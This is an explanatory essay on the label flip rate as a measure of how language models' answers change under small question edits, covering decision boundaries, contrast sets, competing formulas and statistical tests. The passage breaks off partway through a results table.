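# Label flip rate as a test of a model's decision boundary under small edits to questions

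## What a flip is and what it has to do with a decision boundary

The label flip rate is how often a language model's answer changes when researchers slightly edit the question. Some researchers use the rate as evidence of where the model switches from one answer to another. Others use it to grade the edited questions, on the view that an edited question is a better test case if it changes the model's answer.

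*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives a pair of yes/no questions that illustrates the measure: "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?" The first is the original question, which some authors call the pivot, and the second is the edited question. The correct answer, or gold label in machine learning, is the answer that is right whatever the model outputs. It is no for the original question, since penguins and ostriches do not fly, and yes for the edited one. Because replacing "all" with "some" changes the correct answer, it is an answer-changing edit. Rewording the original as "Can every bird fly?" would be an answer-preserving edit, because the correct answer would still be no.

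A flip occurs when the model's answer to the edited question differs from its answer to the original. The correct answer plays no part in that definition, so the same flip can be a success or a failure. A model can answer the two questions in four ways:

| Model's answers (original, then edited) | Edited question: "Do some birds fly?" (correct answer becomes yes) | Edited question: "Can every bird fly?" (correct answer stays no) |
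|---|---|---|
| no, yes | flip; both answers right | flip; second answer wrong |
| no, no | no flip; second answer wrong | no flip; both answers right |
| yes, yes | no flip; first answer wrong | no flip; both answers wrong |
| yes, no | flip; both answers wrong | flip; first answer wrong |

A flip is required after an answer-changing edit and unwarranted after an answer-preserving one. A model can make a required flip and still get both questions wrong, as in the bottom row, where it correctly switches its answer between the "all" and "some" versions but answers both incorrectly. On yes/no questions, a model flips after an answer-changing edit exactly when it gets both questions right or both wrong, and after an answer-preserving edit exactly when it gets only one right. This doesn't hold with three or more options. For example, if the correct decision on a request changes from "approve"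 to "deny" and the model's decision changes from "approve" to "escalate", the model has flipped but has only one answer right.

The label flip rate (LFR) is the number of flips divided by the number of edited questions. *iFlip* (2026), a paper on generating edited texts, writes it as an average over N pairs:

LFR = (1/N) Σ 1[M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ)]

Here M(xᵢ) is the model's answer to original question i, M(x̃ᵢ) is its answer to the edited version, and the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. Four flips in ten edited questions give a rate of 0.4, whichever cells of the table the flips come from. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changes names and number formats in school mathematics problems, defines a flip more narrowly, as a case where the model solves the original and fails the edited version (the top right cell of the table).

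Unwarranted flips are common enough to matter. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool for rewording text without changing its meaning, lists twelve multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly before a harmless rewording of the question and incorrectly after it, with the options held fixed. Flips also go from wrong to right. For one type of edit in the same paper, around fifty answers changed on each model, but the net change in accuracy was close to zero on every model, so looking only at accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

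Most answer-preserving edits are paraphrases, but some are not. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to wording, counts an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. Under the first condition alone, "Do all mammals fly?" would be an answer-preserving edit of the birds question because the answer is still no, even though it is not a paraphrase.

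### Decision boundaries in text

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a model that approves or rejects loans based on two inputs, salary and number of pets. Each applicant is a point on a plane, and a line called the decision boundary separates the approved from the rejected. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 could cross the line by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary more exactly as the set of inputs at which two outputs tie for the highest probability.

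Sentences do not lie on a plane, and there may be no wording at which a model's yes and no tie. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the boundary as the division of all possible inputs by label. In a continuous space, this is equivalent to defining it as the lines where labels tie, because the lines and the regions they separate each determine the other. Only the division carries over to text, but a flip rate needs nothing more, because a flip means that the two questions lie in different regions.

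A flip between two questions does not show exactly where the boundary lies between them. Hong and Roth order quantifiers from strong to weak, from "all" through "almost all", "most", "many" and "some" down to "hardly any". When these are substituted into the birds question, the correct answer changes from no to yes at "almost all", since the great majority of bird species fly, and is no again by "Do hardly any birds fly?" A model that flips between "all" and "some" may have switched at "almost all" or only at "some", and a test of that pair alone cannot show which. A researcher who compared only "all" with "hardly any" would see no flip even in a perfect model, because the correct answer changes to yes and back to no between them.

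Drawing the whole decision boundary of a language model is infeasible because the model outputs a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each possible sequence counts as a separate label. Liang and colleagues estimate that one 8-billion-parameter model has about 10 to the power 169,790 regions. They also criticize earlier work for either reducing the problem to two classes or using "decision boundary" as a metaphor. Studies of flip rates on yes/no questions reduce the problem to two classes by treating every reply that amounts to yes as one label, and they often use the term somewhat metaphorically too.

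A model's decision boundary can be mapped completely when there are few possible inputs. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. They tested all 1,920 combinations on each model, and the answers together show where its boundary lies. When they repeated this with 50 wordings of the prompt on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. So even a fully mapped boundary shifts somewhat with the wording, and the answer to an original question inside the band may flip under almost any edit. Open-ended questions about birds or bowling pins can't all be listed and tested this way, so a flip rate can only sample pairs of points.

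That is why researchers speak of a local boundary. Gardner and colleagues define the local boundary around a question x as the set of all inputs x′ within some distance ε of x, each with its label: {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}. The definition sensibly leaves the distance d open, because a simple measure such as the number of changed words can mislead. That measure puts "Do some birds fly?" close to the original question and "Is every species of bird capable of flight?" far from it, though only the second has the same answer as the original.

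Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that building a distance aligned with the task is as hard as solving the task. A distance is aligned with the task if inputs that share the correct label of x are always closer to x than inputs that do not. Anyone who had such a distance could label new inputs correctly every time by copying the label of the nearest labelled neighbour. No similarity score is enough by itself to certify that an edit has preserved the correct answer, and Gardner and colleagues rely on expert judgment instead.

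Every question in the neighbourhood has two labels, the correct one and the model's, so there are two boundaries. Much confusion about flips comes from treating them as one. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer wants an item's price plus shipping to total less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the correct answer is yes, while a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the correct answer is no. The correct boundary lies between these two fees. One model, GLM-5.3, gave yes a probability of 1.00 at the lower fee and 0.00 at the higher one, so its own boundary lies there too. Perplexity Decider went from 0.86 to 0.84, answering yes both times, and Clef 27B stayed at 0.09, answering no both times. These two models each got one item right, but their boundaries are not between these two fees.

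The label flip rate is calculated by comparing the model's answers only with each other, so it measures the model's own boundary. Researchers need the correct answers to check whether that boundary is in the right place. Even if it is, the labels can be reversed. A model that answered no at 24.03 and yes at 24.05 would have its boundary in the right place but get both answers wrong. Zhuang and colleagues therefore give credit for a change of answer only when the model answers every item in the group correctly.

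### Adversarial examples, contrast examples and counterfactual explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer does not. For questions, it is an unwarranted flip that someone deliberately searched for. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), a theoretical paper on learned predictors, explains why the condition on the correct answer matters. When the truth is fixed, a large change in output must come from the predictor's own sensitivity.

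Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call such inputs "fickle" and pair them with an opposite failure, "obstinate", in which the correct answer changes but the model's does not. They give an example of each from BERT, an early language model, trained to detect duplicate questions. BERT correctly marked "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of another question about the difference between digital and analog. It switched to non-duplicate when "digitized" replaced "digital", but still answered duplicate, with 97.6% confidence, when "sameness" replaced "difference". Other papers call the two failures sensitivity-based and invariance-based, or over-sensitive and over-stable. A flip rate counts only fickle failures, because the model's answer doesn't change in obstinate ones.

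A contrast example is an edited input with a different correct answer from the original. "Do some birds fly?" is one. The definition places no condition on the model, and Gardner and colleagues advise experts to write contrast examples without watching a model's outputs, so that the examples do not drift towards the quirks of one system. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite". A good model leaves its answer alone on an adversarial edit and changes it on a contrast example. (The models they tested did markedly worse on contrast examples than on the original test items.)

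A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit that changes the model's answer, presented to a person as a reason for that answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their salary had been €5,000 higher and they had one fewer outstanding loan. The size of the edit matters here, regardless of which answer is correct. Freiesleben shows why with an alternative applicant who differs from the real one in both salary and gender. If the model ignores gender, that difference has no effect on the decision, but the applicant would read it as a cause. Large edits also flip answers too easily. Mayne and colleagues asked the model o3 to alter the description of a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it returned the largest house the data allowed. Such an edit flips the answer but reveals almost nothing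 about where the model's decision boundary lies.

Some researchers doubt that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ at all, since the same optimization can produce both. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the altered features mean anything to a person. Freiesleben replies with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong. Given an image of a 3, one can still search for the nearest image that the classifier labels 9, so counterfactuals exist, but adversarial examples do not, because nothing can fool it. The reply succeeds at least as a point about definitions, since only an adversarial example has to be an error.

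Freiesleben's framework also uses the term "alternative" for any input that receives a different answer from the original, regardless of how far it is from the original or whether the answer is correct. A flip rate counts only alternatives. Researchers need the correct answer to tell whether a flip is an adversarial example, and they need to check that no smaller edit would change the answer before calling it a counterfactual explanation. An edited question can also fit more than one category. If a model answers no for "all" and yes for "some", the edited question is a contrast example, and it is also a counterfactual if no smaller edit flips the answer. Many papers in language research blur these distinctions by calling any edited question a "counterfactual", even if the model's answer doesn't change.

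### The claim about flips

Hong and Roth study whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers to edited questions, and report flip rates for the questions they use. They argue that edits which keep the surface of a question but flip the label are more informative "because they probe decision boundaries rather than trivial paraphrases". Showing that these edits probe decision boundaries takes different evidence from showing that they are more informative.

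The claim that an answer-flipping edit reveals something about a boundary that a paraphrase does not is much more plausible for edits that change the correct answer than for all edits that flip the model's answer. A paraphrase leaves the correct answer the same, but it can still flip the model's answer, as the rewordings in *perturber* did. Each of those flips revealed part of the model's boundary in a place where the correct boundary has none. But a paraphrase cannot test whether the model's answer changes where it should, because that requires an edit that changes the correct answer.

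Hong and Roth use the flip rate as a measure of quality, so a set of edited questions with a higher flip rate counts as a better set of counterfactuals. They add that the flip rate and the textual similarity score they report with it only approximate quality, and that neither measures whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's answer. The birds table shows another limit, since a model that answers yes for "all" and no for "some" raises the flip rate exactly as much as one that gets both questions right.

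## Choosing a definition and computing the rate

Papers compute label flip rate in different ways. The earlier formula compares the model's answer to the edited question with its answer to the original. Some papers replace one of these with the correct answer or the answer the editor was aiming for, and some leave out questions the model got wrong before the edit. These choices can change the rate by ten points or more, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its formula.

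### What each formula compares

Several papers, including Hong and Roth's, cite *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) as a source for the label flip rate. Ge and colleagues define the same quantity but call it "validity". They explicitly leave out the correct label because they are evaluating methods of explaining a classifier, not the classifier's accuracy. They credit earlier work for the measure, and an overview by the German research centre DFKI lists papers that used it from 2018 onwards.

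Ge and colleagues also got their figures from a search. An explanation method picks out the features it ranks as important, and an algorithm then tries new values for those features until the prediction changes. On census records, where the algorithm could change only one feature, the rate was 0.07 for features picked at random and 0.36 for the features that actually mattered most to the classifier. On film reviews, where the algorithm could freely adjust a word's numerical representation, the rate was 0.87 even for words picked at random. A high rate after a search may therefore be due more to the search than to the choice of what to edit.

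Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, cite the same source but define the rate as the share of edited texts whose correct label has changed. They use a judge model to label each edited text, then compare that label with the original text's correct label. This rate measures the edits and doesn't involve a model under test. They point out that an edited text has to flip the model's prediction if it is meant to explain that prediction, but has to flip the correct label if it is meant to serve as extra training data.

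A third formula mixes the two. Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, compare the model's answer to the edited text with the correct label of the original, yᵢ:

gold-label flip rate = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[M(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ]

The model's answer to the original is missing from this formula. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly and then gives exactly the same answers to the edited ones. Its label flip rate is 0, but its gold-label flip rate is 0.20, because its 20 old mistakes now count as flips. On yes/no questions, the two rates treat every item that the model first got right identically and every item that it first got wrong in opposite ways. If A is the model's accuracy on the originals and w is its flip rate among the originals it got wrong, then

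gold-label flip rate − LFR = (1 − A)(1 − 2w)

The gap between the two rates therefore cannot exceed the model's error rate on the original questions. Hong and Roth report both rates for the same edited questions. In one set, the rate is 0.629 measured against the gold label and 0.534 measured against the model's own answers, a gap of 9.5 percentage points.

Other papers count an edit only if it produces a particular label. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The researchers asked GPT-3 to edit the first sentence to make a requested label correct, then had people label the results. Their label flip rate, the share of edits that received the requested label, averaged 83%. Their soft label flip rate, the share that received any label other than the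 original one, averaged 93%. The gap was wider for edits meant to turn an entailment into a contradiction. Of these, 98% changed the label but only 79% produced a contradiction, so about one in five came out neutral. On yes/no questions the two rates are the same, since there is only one other label.

*AutoCAD* (2022), a paper on generating training data, similarly describes the ideal rate as the share of edits whose correct label is the requested one. Finding the correct labels would require human labelling, so the paper uses a classifier's predictions instead. The rate therefore depends on both the edits and the classifier, and a low rate doesn't show which is at fault.

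A paper can use one criterion to produce edits and another to score them. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduced iFlip, which keeps revising a text until the model gives a requested label. The paper's label flip rate, however, counts any change of label. If an edit is meant to change the model's label for a news article from "World" to "Business" but changes it to "Sports" instead, it counts as a success even though it missed the requested label.

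To see the differences, suppose the original sentences are "A woman is carrying shopping bags" and "A woman has shopping bags", where the first entails the second. An editor who wants a contradiction changes the first to "A woman is chatting", which makes the correct label neutral. The model answers neutral before and after the edit.

| Version | What it counts | This item |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip rate | model's new answer differs from its old answer | no flip |
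| Gold-label flip rate | model's new answer differs from the original's correct label | flip |
| Target flip rate | correct label of the edited text is the requested one | no flip |
| Soft label flip rate | correct label of the edited text differs from the original's | flip |
| Label flip rate on items first answered correctly | model's new answer differs from its old answer | left out |

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) define the last version, the "label flip score", in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*. They say they count flips only among texts that the classifier first labelled correctly, but divide by the size of the whole test set. Their film-review classifier was about 93% accurate, so this method would have capped the score near 93, yet they report scores as high as 100. They must have applied the restriction to both the flips and the total, or to neither.

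Restricting the rate to questions the model first answered correctly makes the label flip rate equal to the gold-label flip rate. On yes/no questions, it also ensures that every required flip ends in a right answer, because pairs with two wrong answers drop out. But two models are then scored on different questions, and the weaker model probably on easier ones. A fair comparison uses only the questions that both models first answered correctly.

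The plain label flip rate over all pairs is best for testing a model's decision boundary because it is the only version in the table that compares the model's two answers on every item. It should be reported with the model's accuracy on the original and edited questions, for reasons shown in the arithmetic below. The target or soft rate is better for judging training data.

### Which edits enter the total

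Filtering can make a flip rate meaningless. *AutoCAD* discards every edit for which the classifier doesn't predict the requested label, so a rate computed on the remaining edits would always be 100%. The paper therefore computes the rate on all generated edits. The best version of its generator reached 69%, compared with 24% for an untrained version that replaced random words.

Repeated attempts also raise the rate. Wang, Wang and Feldhus define flip@k as the share of texts for which at least one of the first k revisions flips the label, and Song and colleagues report one rate that counts a success if any of three edits flips it. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of flipping the label, three attempts would give a rate of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But the attempts are related, and Song and colleagues saw only a small rise from one edit to three. Still, a rate for the best of several attempts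 can't be compared with a rate for single edits.

Researchers also need a rule for replies that fit none of the allowed answers. If a model flips on 42 of 100 edited questions and replies "it depends" to 10 others, the rate is 0.42 if those 10 count as no flip, 0.47 if they are excluded from the total, and 0.52 if they count as flips. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

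"Flip rate" also has an unrelated use. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) uses "answer flip rate" for how often a model abandons a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one, with the question unchanged.

### Required and unwarranted flips in one number

Any set of edited questions divides into those with a new correct answer and those with the old one. Let s be the share of answer-changing edits, r the flip rate on those edits (the required-flip rate) and u the flip rate on answer-preserving edits (the unwarranted-flip rate). The flips in the whole set are the flips in the two parts added together, so

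LFR = s · r + (1 − s) · u

This holds for any number of possible answers. Consider two models tested on the same 100 pairs, of which 60 have answer-changing edits and 40 have answer-preserving ones:

| | Flips on 60 answer-changing edits | Flips on 40 answer-preserving edits | LFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 36 (r = 0.60) | 6 (u = 0.15) | 0.42 |
| Model 2 | 24 (r = 0.40) | 18 (u = 0.45) | 0.42 |

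Models 1 and 2 have the same label flip rate, but Model 1 changes its answer four times as often when it should as when it shouldn't, while Model 2 changes its answer slightly more often when it shouldn't. On this set, a model with a label flip rate of 0.42 could have a required-flip rate anywhere from 0.03, if it flips on every answer-preserving edit, to 0.70, if it flips on none of them.

The flip rate depends on the mix of edits as well as on the model. If Model 1 kept the same values of r and u, its flip rate would be about 0.56 on a set with 90% answer-changing edits and about 0.29 on a set with 30%. So a difference in flip rate between two sets of edited questions may reflect only their mix of edits.

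A perfect model scores s, which is 0.60 here. A model can exceed s only by making unwarranted flips, so a score above s is not better. A model that scored 0.70 on this set must have flipped on at least 10 of the 40 answer-preserving edits. Anyone who reports a label flip rate on a mixed set should therefore give r and u separately. This requires knowing the correct answer to every edited question, and a later section discusses who should supply those answers.

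### Yes/no questions and accuracy

When every edit changes the correct answer to a yes/no question, the label flip rate follows from three accuracy figures. Let A be the share of original questions the model answers correctly, B the share of edited questions it answers correctly and C the share of pairs in which it answers both correctly. As the birds table showed, a flip after such an edit means that both answers are right or both are wrong. Pairs with at least one right answer make up A + B − C of the total, because adding A and B counts the pairs with two right answers twice. Pairs with two wrong answers make up the rest, 1 − A − B + C. Adding the pairs with two right answers gives

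LFR = 1 − A − B + 2C

With A = 0.90, B = 0.70 and C = 0.65, the rate is 1 − 0.90 − 0.70 + 1.30 = 0.70. Pairs with two right answers contribute 0.65 to this rate, and pairs with two wrong answers contribute 0.05. The rate on items first answered correctly is C/A, or 0.72.

The label flip rate can't be computed from the two accuracies without C. With A = 0.90 and B = 0.70, C could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.70, so the label flip rate could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80. The gold-label flip rate equals B for these edits, because any answer that differs from the old correct one is the new correct one, so it adds no information beyond the accuracy on edited questions.

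Published accuracies can thus be enough to compute a flip rate that a paper does not report. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a classifier on 488 film reviews and on versions that experts had edited for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets. The classifier was right on 96.31% of the originals, 84.84% of the edited reviews, and both reviews in 81.56% of the pairs. If every edit reversed the sentiment of the review, the classifier changed its label on 400 pairs, a flip rate of 0.82. It got both reviews right in 398 of these pairs and both wrong in 2, so nearly all its flips were correct. This is typical of an accurate model, but for a weak model, pairs with two wrong answers can make up much of the rate.

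For answer-preserving edits to yes/no questions, a flip means that exactly one answer is right, and the formula becomes

LFR = A + B − 2C

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 make film reviews harder to classify without changing their sentiment. Accuracy was 93.35% on the originals and 88.82% on the edited reviews, with both predictions right in 85.22% of pairs. If GPT-3.5 did preserve the sentiment, the formula gives a flip rate of about 12%. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points because flips in opposite directions partly cancelled out, as with the rewordings in *perturber*.

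With three or more options, accuracies only set limits on the label flip rate. After an answer-changing edit, a model that answered both versions correctly must have flipped, but in every other case it may or may not have, so the rate lies between C and 1. After an answer-preserving edit, the rate lies between A + B − 2C and 1 − C, depending on how often the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

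### The rate for unrelated questions

A useful reference point is the rate that would result if the model's two answers had nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a model answers yes to a share p of the original questions and a share q of the edited ones. If the answers are independent, it goes from yes to no with probability p(1 − q) and from no to yes with probability q(1 − p), so

chance rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

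If the model answers yes to half the questions in either set, the chance rate is 0.5, regardless of how it answers the other set. Pairing each original yes/no question with a random question from a balanced set would therefore give a label flip rate of 0.5.

The chance rate changes considerably when the model's answers are skewed. A model that answers yes to 80% of both sets has a chance rate of 0.32, and one that answers yes to 90% of both has a chance rate of 0.18. If it answers yes to 90% of the originals and only 10% of the edited questions, the chance rate is 0.82. So if an editor mostly turns questions whose answer is yes into questions whose answer is no, a model can get a high flip rate merely by answering yes at different rates on the two sets.

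With more options, the chance rate is 1 − Σ pⱼqⱼ, where pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of answer j on the original and edited questions. If all k answers are equally common, this is 1 − 1/k, or 0.67 for three options and 0.75 for four. Skew lowers the chance rate here too. If one of three answers makes up 80% of both sets and the others 10% each, it is 0.34. Researchers can also estimate the chance rate by randomly re-pairing the edited questions with the originals and computing the flip rate again.

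A label flip rate can fall below the chance rate, because small edits leave most of a text unchanged and a model's two answers usually agree more often than unrelated answers would. For news articles with four equally common topics, the chance rate is 0.75. The three older methods that Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested on such articles had label flip rates between 0.16 and 0.64, while the versions of iFlip ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. The older methods still did clearly better on this measure than making no edit, which would score 0. A rate of 0.64 is below chance for four topics but above it for a balanced yes/no task, so rates from tasks with different numbers of answers aren't directly comparable.

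A flip rate near chance does not prove that a model's answers to the original and edited questions are unrelated. On yes/no questions where the edit changes the correct answer, a model that makes half of the required flips also scores 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires control conditions such as a paraphrase baseline, which a later section covers.

### Confidence intervals and comparisons

A label flip rate is a proportion, so the usual methods for proportions apply. For a rate f from N independent pairs, the simplest 95% confidence interval is f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/N). With 42 flips in 100 pairs, this gives 0.42 ± 0.10. Narrowing the margin to ± 0.03 would take about 1,000 pairs.

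The simple interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If a model makes no unwarranted flips in 40 pairs, the interval has a width of zero, as though the true rate were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[f + z²/2N ± z √(f(1 − f)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.09 for no flips in 40 pairs, and from 0.33 to 0.52 for 42 flips in 100. The separate rates r and u have wider intervals than the overall rate because each is computed from fewer pairs. Model 1's unwarranted-flip rate of 0.15, from 40 pairs, has an interval from 0.07 to 0.29.

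Comparing two models on the same pairs calls for a different method. Some questions are easier to flip than others, so the models' results are not independent. McNemar's test deals with this by using only the pairs on which the models differ. If b is the number of pairs on which only Model 1 flips and c the number on which only Model 2 does, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer. It gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

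On the 60 answer-changing edits, Model 1 flipped on 36 and Model 2 on 24. If both flipped on the same 20 pairs, then b = 16 and c = 4, so χ² = 7.2 and p = 0.007 (0.012 with the exact version). The difference of 0.20 between the two rates has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.34. If both flipped on only 5 of the same pairs, then b = 31 and c = 19, so χ² = 2.9 and p = 0.09. The flip rates are 0.60 and 0.40 in both cases, but only the first result is significant. Papers that compare models should therefore include b and c, or the answers themselves, alongside the rates.

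On the 40 answer-preserving edits, the models flipped 6 and 18 times, and the exact test gives p below 0.03 however much the flips overlap. On all 100 pairs together, the test can't detect a difference because each model flipped 42 times, so b and c must be equal and χ² is 0. The test has to be run separately on the two kinds of edit to detect that the models behave differently.

McNemar's test can also compare one model's flip rates under two kinds of edit, if both are applied to the same original questions. Comparing the flip rates of two models on different questions requires an ordinary test for two independent proportions.

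All these methods assume that the pairs are independent, but they often aren't, because researchers tend to write several edits of each original question. If the model is close to its boundary on a question, most of the edits may flip its answer. Suppose that 100 pairs come from 20 originals with five edits each. If all five edits of a question nearly always give the same result, the set contains little more information than 20 pairs would, and the interval around 0.42 widens to about 0.23 to 0.63. Resampling whole questions accounts for this. Nikeghbal and colleagues do so for their own flip rates with a cluster bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the results for each question together, recompute the rate, and repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recomputed rates can serve as the interval. The same procedure works for the difference between two models'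 flip rates, if each draw includes both models' answers to the same questions.

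## Why an edit that changes the right answer can tell more than a paraphrase

A model can get many questions right from surface cues, such as particular words, their order or a familiar opening, without doing the task the questions are meant to test. If an edit keeps those cues but changes the correct answer, a model that relies on the cues gives the old answer, while a model that does the task gives the new one. After a paraphrase, the cues and the task usually still lead to the same answer, so the two models can't be told apart.

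Swapping the names in "Is the Eiffel Tower taller than Big Ben?" gives "Is Big Ben taller than the Eiffel Tower?" and changes the correct answer from yes to no. A model that looks only at which words a question contains and how often each occurs cannot make the required flip, because both questions contain the same words. A model that answers yes to everything also gets the swapped question wrong, but it never flips on a paraphrase, so it would have a perfect unwarranted-flip rate of 0 on any set of paraphrases.

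### What one unflipped answer is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model relying on a shortcut keeps its answer after the swap with probability 0.95, and that a model comparing the heights keeps it with probability 0.10. An unchanged answer then favours the shortcut by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a shortcut at about 90%. A changed answer would favour comparing the heights by 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. After an ordinary paraphrase, both models might keep their answer with probability 0.95. The ratio would then be 1, so an unchanged answer would favour neither explanation.

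The figure of 9.5 depends heavily on the 0.10. If the edited question is much harder than the original, a model with no shortcut may also keep its old answer half the time, and the ratio falls to 1.9. The test is therefore convincing only if the edited questions are about as easy as the originals for anyone who does the task. More questions help, but two unflipped answers would favour the shortcut by about 90 to 1 only if they were independent evidence, and answers to similar edits rarely are.

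### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues built their contrast sets because the people who write test questions leave patterns in them. In SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs labelled as entailment. In DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. A model that learns such patterns from one part of a dataset also does well on the rest. A small edit that changes the right answer leaves most of the patterns in place, so they now lead to a wrong answer.

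"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, covering reading comprehension, sentiment, grammar, the order of events and reasoning about images. People who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, edited the items by hand without using a model. In DROP, for example, they changed "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events. The researchers tested one strong model per dataset on the original and edited items, and calculated its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it got the original and every edited version right. On four datasets, they also tested themselves on items that someone else had edited.

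| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
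| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a described cause) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models lost between 5 and 26 points on the ten datasets. People lost about 1 point on IMDb and Perspectrum, so harder questions can't explain much of the models' drop there. The human comparison is weaker evidence for Quoref, where people lost 7 points and the model lost 15. DROP had no human comparison, and some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps. But the model scored 67.5 on those edits and only 47.3 on edits that reordered events, which fits a shortcut better than it fits general difficulty.

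Consistency scores can't be compared between datasets without accounting for set size. An IMDb set has one edited review, while a BoolQ set has about five edited questions. If the BoolQ model's errors had been spread randomly across sets, it would have got about 17% of sets entirely right. It got 59.0% entirely right, so its errors were concentrated in certain sets. Around most questions, its decision boundary was correct everywhere the experts tested it.

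The clearest example of a shortcut is from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs, although parsers of its type scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it was essentially choosing based on the words "demanded talks with" and ignoring what followed. A paraphrase that kept those three words would not have revealed this.

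All these models are long obsolete, so the scores are now history. The method has lasted better.

### Undersensitivity

A low score on edited questions does not show whether the model kept its old answer or gave a new wrong one. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) looked for the first failure, which they call undersensitivity and Chen and colleagues call "obstinate". In one example, BERT read a passage about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline and was asked what the fort was renamed. It correctly answered San Mateo, with probability 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, it gave the same answer with probability 0.99. It could have replied that the question had no answer, and its training data included many questions for which that was correct.

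Welbl and colleagues searched for such cases by replacing names in a question with other names of the same type. They ran the model up to 7,680 times per question, until an edit made it more confident in its old answer. The search succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a stronger model. It needed only one of the many edits tried on a question to succeed, so neither figure can be compared with a required-flip rate for single edits.

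Some edits were also invalid. Of 100 successful name swaps that the researchers read, 84 produced a sensible question that needed a different answer or had none. At that rate, BERT's 54.7% would fall to about 46%. When they swapped ordinary words instead of names, only 51 of 100 were valid.

A training experiment in the same paper connects undersensitivity to shortcuts. The researchers trained BERT on passages that each contained only one date, so that it could answer any "when" question by picking out the date. They then tested it on passages with several dates, where it got 48.9% of answers exactly right. Adding edited, unanswerable questions to the training data raised this to 58.4%. A model trained without the one-date restriction scored 73.2%, so the edited questions recovered about two-fifths of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

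### Both kinds of edit on the same questions

If the argument is right, a model that relies on a shortcut will do better after paraphrases than after edits that change the answer. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested this on Wikipedia passages containing a negation. Crowdworkers edited the passage and kept the question the same. They paraphrased the negated statement, changed what the negation applies to (its scope), or removed the negation to make the statement affirmative. The scores below are the percentages of questions a model answered correctly for both the original passage and the edited one.

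| | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
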